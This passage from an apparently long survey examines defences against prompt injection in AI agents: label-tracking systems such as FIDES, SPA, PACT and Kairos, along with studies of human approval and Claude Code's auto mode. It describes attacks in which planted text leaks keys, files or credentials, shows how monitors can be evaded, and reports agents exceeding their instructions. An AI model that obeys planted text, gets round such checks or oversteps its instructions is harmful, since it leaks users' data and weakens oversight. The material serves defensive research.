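On average, FIDES recovered only about a fifth of the tasks that the ordinary agent lost when label checks were added. It did worse on travel because many travel tools could already run in an untrusted conversation, and GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better and raised the travel figure to 68%. With o1, FIDES completed on average 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with label checks.

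Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the FIDES planner from opening a hidden variable and carrying on. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo counted a few as successes, but Costa and colleagues looked at each one and found that it had failed, for example because the software had blocked the harmful action.

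The tested version didn't use limited-format answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how useful or safe such answers are.

Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Hiding text from the planner can also lead to poor decisions. In one task, the user asked for a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner had access to the transaction amounts but not the descriptions, so it flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password.

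Each question to the quarantined model adds a turn, which takes time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues have not optimised FIDES for speed. FIDES also doesn't hide which tools the agent calls, so someone who can watch the calls may be able to infer a little about the private data behind them.

### SPA: data saved for a later request

Planted text has more time to do harm when an assistant remembers earlier work. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the invoice, the account number may be the attacker's. The attack needs no hidden instruction, because the user asked the agent to pay the invoice.

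Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. It then checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a policy. SPA saves each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of what Monday's result contains, but not the result itself. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number keeps its original label, so a policy can block a payment to that account.

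Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero. Girrens and Wang also split each task into several requests to test the agent's memory. In this test, the checks reduced the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%.

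The checks could add little protection in this test because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Those attacks mainly planted instructions, which a fixed plan ignores with or without labels. The checks are meant for cases like the false account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test provides little evidence about delayed attacks of that kind. A company whose assistant pays invoices would be unwise to turn the checks off because of these figures.

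### Checking one argument at a time

Some of a tool's arguments (the values it receives) matter more than others, as a payment's destination matters more than its note. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present PACT, a system that therefore gives every argument a role, such as destination, command, credential or content. If a user asks for a summary of a web page to be emailed to the boss, the page may supply the content of the email but not the recipient. PACT checks each call just before it runs and tracks where each value came from across steps, so the agent can still change its plan while it works.

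CaMeL's policies can examine each argument of a call, and FIDES can require a trusted recipient for an untrusted message, so Fan and colleagues' claim that the two systems judge only whole calls is inaccurate. PACT's more useful contribution is to assign roles automatically, so nobody has to write a separate policy for every tool.

With GPT-4o-mini, PACT completed 46.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 59.8% for an undefended agent and 30.9% for the team's own version of CaMeL. None of the attacks succeeded against PACT or CaMeL. The utility figures are encouraging, but the security test had only 27 attacks, and the undefended agent resisted 24 of them. Stopping all 27 is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 10%.

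When people supplied the correct roles and origins, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. On 20 real MCP tools, its automatic methods correctly identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins. These errors matter more than the check's delay, which is almost always under 0.3 milliseconds. If PACT labels a stranger's text as the user's, its rules will let the stranger choose the recipient.

### Kairos: enforcement outside the agent

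CaMeL, FIDES and PACT all need control over how the agent calls its tools. A company can't add that control to a closed product, and a script that the agent writes and runs may do things that never appear as tool calls. Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, instead runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks every change to the user's files and every network request at the virtual machine's boundary.

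Kairos uses a short policy file that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and who may receive it. It allows an action immediately if the values that determine what the action does, such as a web address, match something from a trusted source and the policy permits sending the data to that destination. It refuses actions that a rule forbids and holds the rest. While actions are held, the agent continues on a temporary copy of the files, and a second model later decides whether to make the held changes permanent. Kairos can't postpone a request whose answer the agent needs, so the second model reviews it before it is sent.

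Suppose a setup guide from an outsider tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos holds the change instead. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. Kairos blocks the request, and the second model discards the script because of this attempt.

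With GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything it would have held, the agent completed only 42.7%, while attack success hardly changed. About half of the completed tasks therefore depended on the second model, which also increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack.

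Kairos also worked on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed. When there was no attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 51.7% of them with Kairos and 53.3% without a defence. Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but under attack the agent completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence.

The weakness is that the second model has to read the outsider's text to judge a held action. In AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each injection up to six times, 8.8% of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded. The successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. Users make a very similar request when they ask an assistant to deal with a ticket or fix a reported bug.

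Kairos recognises data by comparing values, so an agent can defeat it by changing them. It would not recognise private code encoded as it was in Legit Security's attack on GitLab Duo, although the unfamiliar web address would still go to the second model. AgentDojo also doesn't test the virtual machine itself, because its tools are simulated and Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos to them through an adapter.

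### When labels are too strict

All of these systems sometimes block harmless work because they treat data as less trusted or more secret than it is. Software can't tell which parts of the input a model used, so it usually assumes the model used all of it. In SPA's single-request test, the label checks rejected about 53% of plans, typically because a plan used outside data in an action that required more trust.

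The labels are often crude. Costa and colleagues treated all email bodies as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used an email body, even when the email came from the user's coworkers. A collaborative platform could label text more precisely because it knows who posted each comment. On a wiki, though, a label listing everyone who can edit a page would often include nearly the whole company.

Some researchers try to identify which messages affected an answer and then regenerate it from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label, but the method needs more model calls.

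Kairos has a related problem in long tasks. When the second model approves an action, the data that action relies on stays untrusted, so Kairos may hold the next action that uses the same data. On AgentDyn, the success rate fell to 90% of its usual level in tasks where the agent had to continue past one held action, and to 62% in tasks with two or more.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's creators acknowledge that users must write policies and keep them up to date. Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous", because he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permissions after two decades working on application security. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because each set of tasks would have needed extensive policies.

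FIDES needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo. Using a few general policies is more practical but blocks more legitimate work. PACT drafts its rules from tool descriptions, and given the error rates above, it is risky to use those rules without checking them.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation of CaMeL, whose policies check only one tool call at a time. Their extension, CaMeLoT, can enforce a rule about the whole run, such as requiring the assistant to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. A language model can help translate a plain-English rule into a formal one, but someone still has to check the translation.

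The platform is best placed to write most policies. Atlassian knows which Jira field holds the customer's login and who can read each comment, while a small company using Jira may know neither. The company should then only have to decide matters specific to its business, such as who may approve a refund.

### Raising the trust of one value

A help desk assistant has to act on some outside data to be useful, so these systems need some form of endorsement. The safest method is for ordinary code to compare a value with a trusted record. For example, if the quarantined model extracts an order number from a ticket, the help desk's software can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. An attacker then gains nothing by getting the model to return another customer's order number.

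In PACT, a trusted procedure can approve a value for only one role, and the value keeps the record of its origin. An address approved as the destination of a reply therefore doesn't become acceptable as a command. In Kairos, the second model's approval of an action covers only that action.

Another option is to run a document through a prompt injection detector and mark it as trusted if the detector finds nothing. Costa and colleagues mention this but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantees. A detector would be a poor choice for an issue thread, because any instruction it missed would count as trusted everywhere the text goes. The software can also ask a person, but people who see too many requests stop reading them.

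### Use on collaborative platforms

It is unclear whether any collaborative platform runs a complete design of this kind in a product. GitHub's Agentic Workflows come closest, since they label text and handle writes in a separate job. But the model that plans the work also reads every comment the filter lets through, so an outsider's text can affect the plan whenever a team lets that text through. GitLab's two-agent code reviews fall short because the posting agent reads the first agent's notes, which is the kind of unfiltered handover Willison warned against in 2023.

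Microsoft is an obvious candidate to deploy FIDES, since it developed the system and sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Costa and colleagues report only benchmark results. FIDES suits Copilot fairly well because Copilot mostly answers questions, and the quarantined model can summarize documents without the planner reading them.

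## Human approval and the work it costs

When CaMeL's policies don't settle whether to allow an action, the software is meant to ask the user. Most products rely on this safeguard much more heavily, asking the user for approval before the assistant posts, sends or deletes something. In 2023 Willison predicted that this would probably fail because people would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Recent usage data and experiments largely support his prediction.

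### What a request should show

Suppose the assistant in the upload bug thread has followed the stranger's planted instruction and is about to post private code in a comment. To decide whether to approve the comment, the maintainer needs to see its exact text, who will be able to read it, where the code came from and that the stranger's log led to the search. A request containing only "Post a comment on this issue?" would look fine to the maintainer, who was expecting a comment.

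*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all permitted, so only the file's history shows the problem.

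They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
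| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Fuller requests cut harmful approvals by more than half but doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the harmful actions, though such actions were far more common in the test than they would be at work.

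Real approval requests often resemble the first two rows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do. Workplace assistants have similar problems. Notion AI asked for approval after the data had left, and Supabase warns that part of a tool call may be off screen. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and finds large gaps in transparency and user control. GitHub and Jira record who wrote each comment, but a request that contains only a command or tool call doesn't show whose text led to it.

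Products also differ in which actions need a person's approval. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) checked 599 possible outcomes, such as reading a credentials file. Gemini CLI's default mode required the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes the agent could bring about. Codex's "Ask for approval" mode required it for 279 of 597, and OpenCode, another coding agent, required it for none of 537. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the normal file editor, but the agent can still change files through the shell.

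### How often people approve

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

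The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching the agent and stepping in may work well when it chooses a clumsy way to fix a bug. This is much less useful against leaks, because interrupting the agent can't recall a private file it has already published.

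Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. People were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, and least careful about access to the internet and connected tools, which are common routes for data to leave a system. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The survey used self-reported data, and its sample was not representative.

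### What people catch in experiments

Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might refuse more often.

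Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a second model, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People outside the software industry did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

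| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval requests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules that the participant set beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Sending doubtful cases to a person therefore helps only if the person notices what is wrong. Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants set 81% of the rules to "ask" and later approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests a reason for choosing "ask", since the software practitioners it studied found the same permission acceptable or not depending on the task, its scope and the environment.

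Some of Yan's unrequested actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake. But participants who approved each action individually still let the assistant read private messages 35% of the time.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found, in interviews and other early work with 12 people, that users often didn't notice lapses in their oversight. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that people who delegate a task stop asking whether something is safe and instead ask whether it is done.

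### Removing requests with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in chosen folders and contact only approved servers. Within those limits, commands run without an approval request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user normally has to approve a new network domain the first time a command needs it.

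This removed 84% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to be able to judge shell commands, so it uses a stronger barrier, a virtual machine, for its general office assistant, Claude Cowork.

Attackers can still steal data through an approved server. In one reported attack on Cowork, a file with planted instructions also contained the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact that service to work.

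The 84% reduction probably wouldn't carry over to a help desk. A help desk assistant takes most of its actions on a remote service it must be able to reach, and a sandbox around the engineer's laptop can't distinguish a harmless reply from one containing another customer's data.

### Approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests with decisions by a second model. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

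1. Tools that can't change anything, and edits to files within the project, need no approval.
2. A detector scans the results of tool calls and warns Claude if they seem to contain planted instructions.
3. A second model examines each remaining action before it runs. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it has flagged.
4. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

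The second model receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or Claude's explanations, so an outsider's text can't reach it directly.

Its published error rates depend heavily on the kind of action:

| Actions tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
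| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Plainly dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting a project's history. A support engineer's instruction to "deal with this ticket" is just as vague about which actions it authorises.

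An outside test had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the second model, but that model also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine.

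The evidence on planted text is more encouraging, though it mostly reflects the main model's own resistance. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the second model could make little difference. OpenAI's equivalent had a larger effect, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

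Auto mode now also checks whether code is going to a public or private place. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. That mistake would have been very similar to PixelLeak. The check resembles the strict rule about recipients, but a model makes the judgement.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

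### When the Rule of Two requires supervision

Meta's Rule of Two requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation" for any session in which an assistant processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or data, and can take actions. Meta's reasoning is that the worst attacks need to use an outsider's text to reach private data and then take an action, so removing any one of the three properties prevents them.

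Many ordinary jobs need all three properties. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, searches the user's mailbox and sends replies. A support assistant reads a customer's ticket, consults internal records and answers. Meta suggests ways to remove one property, such as letting the email assistant read only trusted senders or write only to trusted recipients. An agent may also change properties during a session. For instance, it may search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

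In practice the properties are hard to separate. A commentary on Meta's post raises the question of how software would distinguish untrusted spam from private email when both are in the same inbox. A support ticket is even harder to classify, because it may contain both a customer's private details and planted instructions.

Two properties can also be enough to cause harm, as in PixelLeak or a harmful push to a public library. An assistant that can read a ticket and internal records but can't write anything may still give the engineer a false summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation or an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The experiments above suggest that users often do this, so human approval is a weak substitute for removing a property.

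### Thirty tickets a day

The number of approval requests depends on which actions need approval. Suppose a support engineer uses an assistant on 30 tickets a day, 20 from customers and 10 from fellow engineers with the same permissions. For each ticket, the assistant makes five reads: the ticket, the account record, the list of known faults, the engineers' notes and a help page. It then makes three writes: it assigns the ticket to the engineer, chooses a category from a fixed list and posts a reply. Apart from the customers' tickets, everything it reads comes from staff or the company's own systems.

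The times below use the medians from Hossain and colleagues' study, 16.3 seconds for a short description and 33.2 seconds for their fullest design.

| What needs approval | Requests per day | Time with short requests | Time with full requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 30 × 8 = 240 | 65 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Every write | 30 × 3 = 90 | 24 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Every write in a session that has read an outsider's text | 20 × 3 = 60 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes |
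| Only writes that an outsider's text influenced | 20 × 2 = 40 | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |

The last row leaves out the assignment because the assistant assigns every ticket to the engineer, regardless of the ticket's content. The customer's words can affect only the category and the reply. If a policy also accepts any category from the fixed list, as FIDES could, 20 requests remain.

An engineer who handled this many requests would soon get faster, but probably also less careful. Anthropic's testers rarely caught a dangerous command after 50 requests. The engineer would reach 50 requests during the seventh ticket if every action needed approval, during the seventeenth if every write did, and not at all with 40 requests. The comparison is rough because the testers were running shell commands in a single session.

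The two smaller totals depend on reliable records of who wrote each piece of text. If the assistant also searches old tickets, customers' text enters the sessions for the engineers' own tickets too, and software that labels whole sessions makes 90 requests again. The unnecessary requests only waste time, but recording a customer's words as an employee's is dangerous because the engineer never sees a request.

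Such mistakes are easy to make. An engineer may paste a customer's text into the chat, where it looks like the engineer's own request. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The employee ran it, and when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. Notes that an assistant posts under an employee's name can also carry an outsider's instructions.

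Automatic tracking has gaps too. A monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, which follows data from file to file, caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 60% without the links between files, and 64% when some activity records were missing. PACT's automatic methods got the origin wrong for more than a fifth of the values they checked on real tools. If every error favoured the customer, about nine of the 40 writes each day would skip approval.

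A help desk without a reliable record of authors could instead require approval for every reply, whoever seems to have influenced it. That would mean 30 approval requests a day, which would take about 17 minutes to review with full requests. Many engineers would want to read those replies before sending them anyway. The assignment and category could go through without approval, provided that ordinary code limits the assignment to the engineer's own name and the category to the fixed list.
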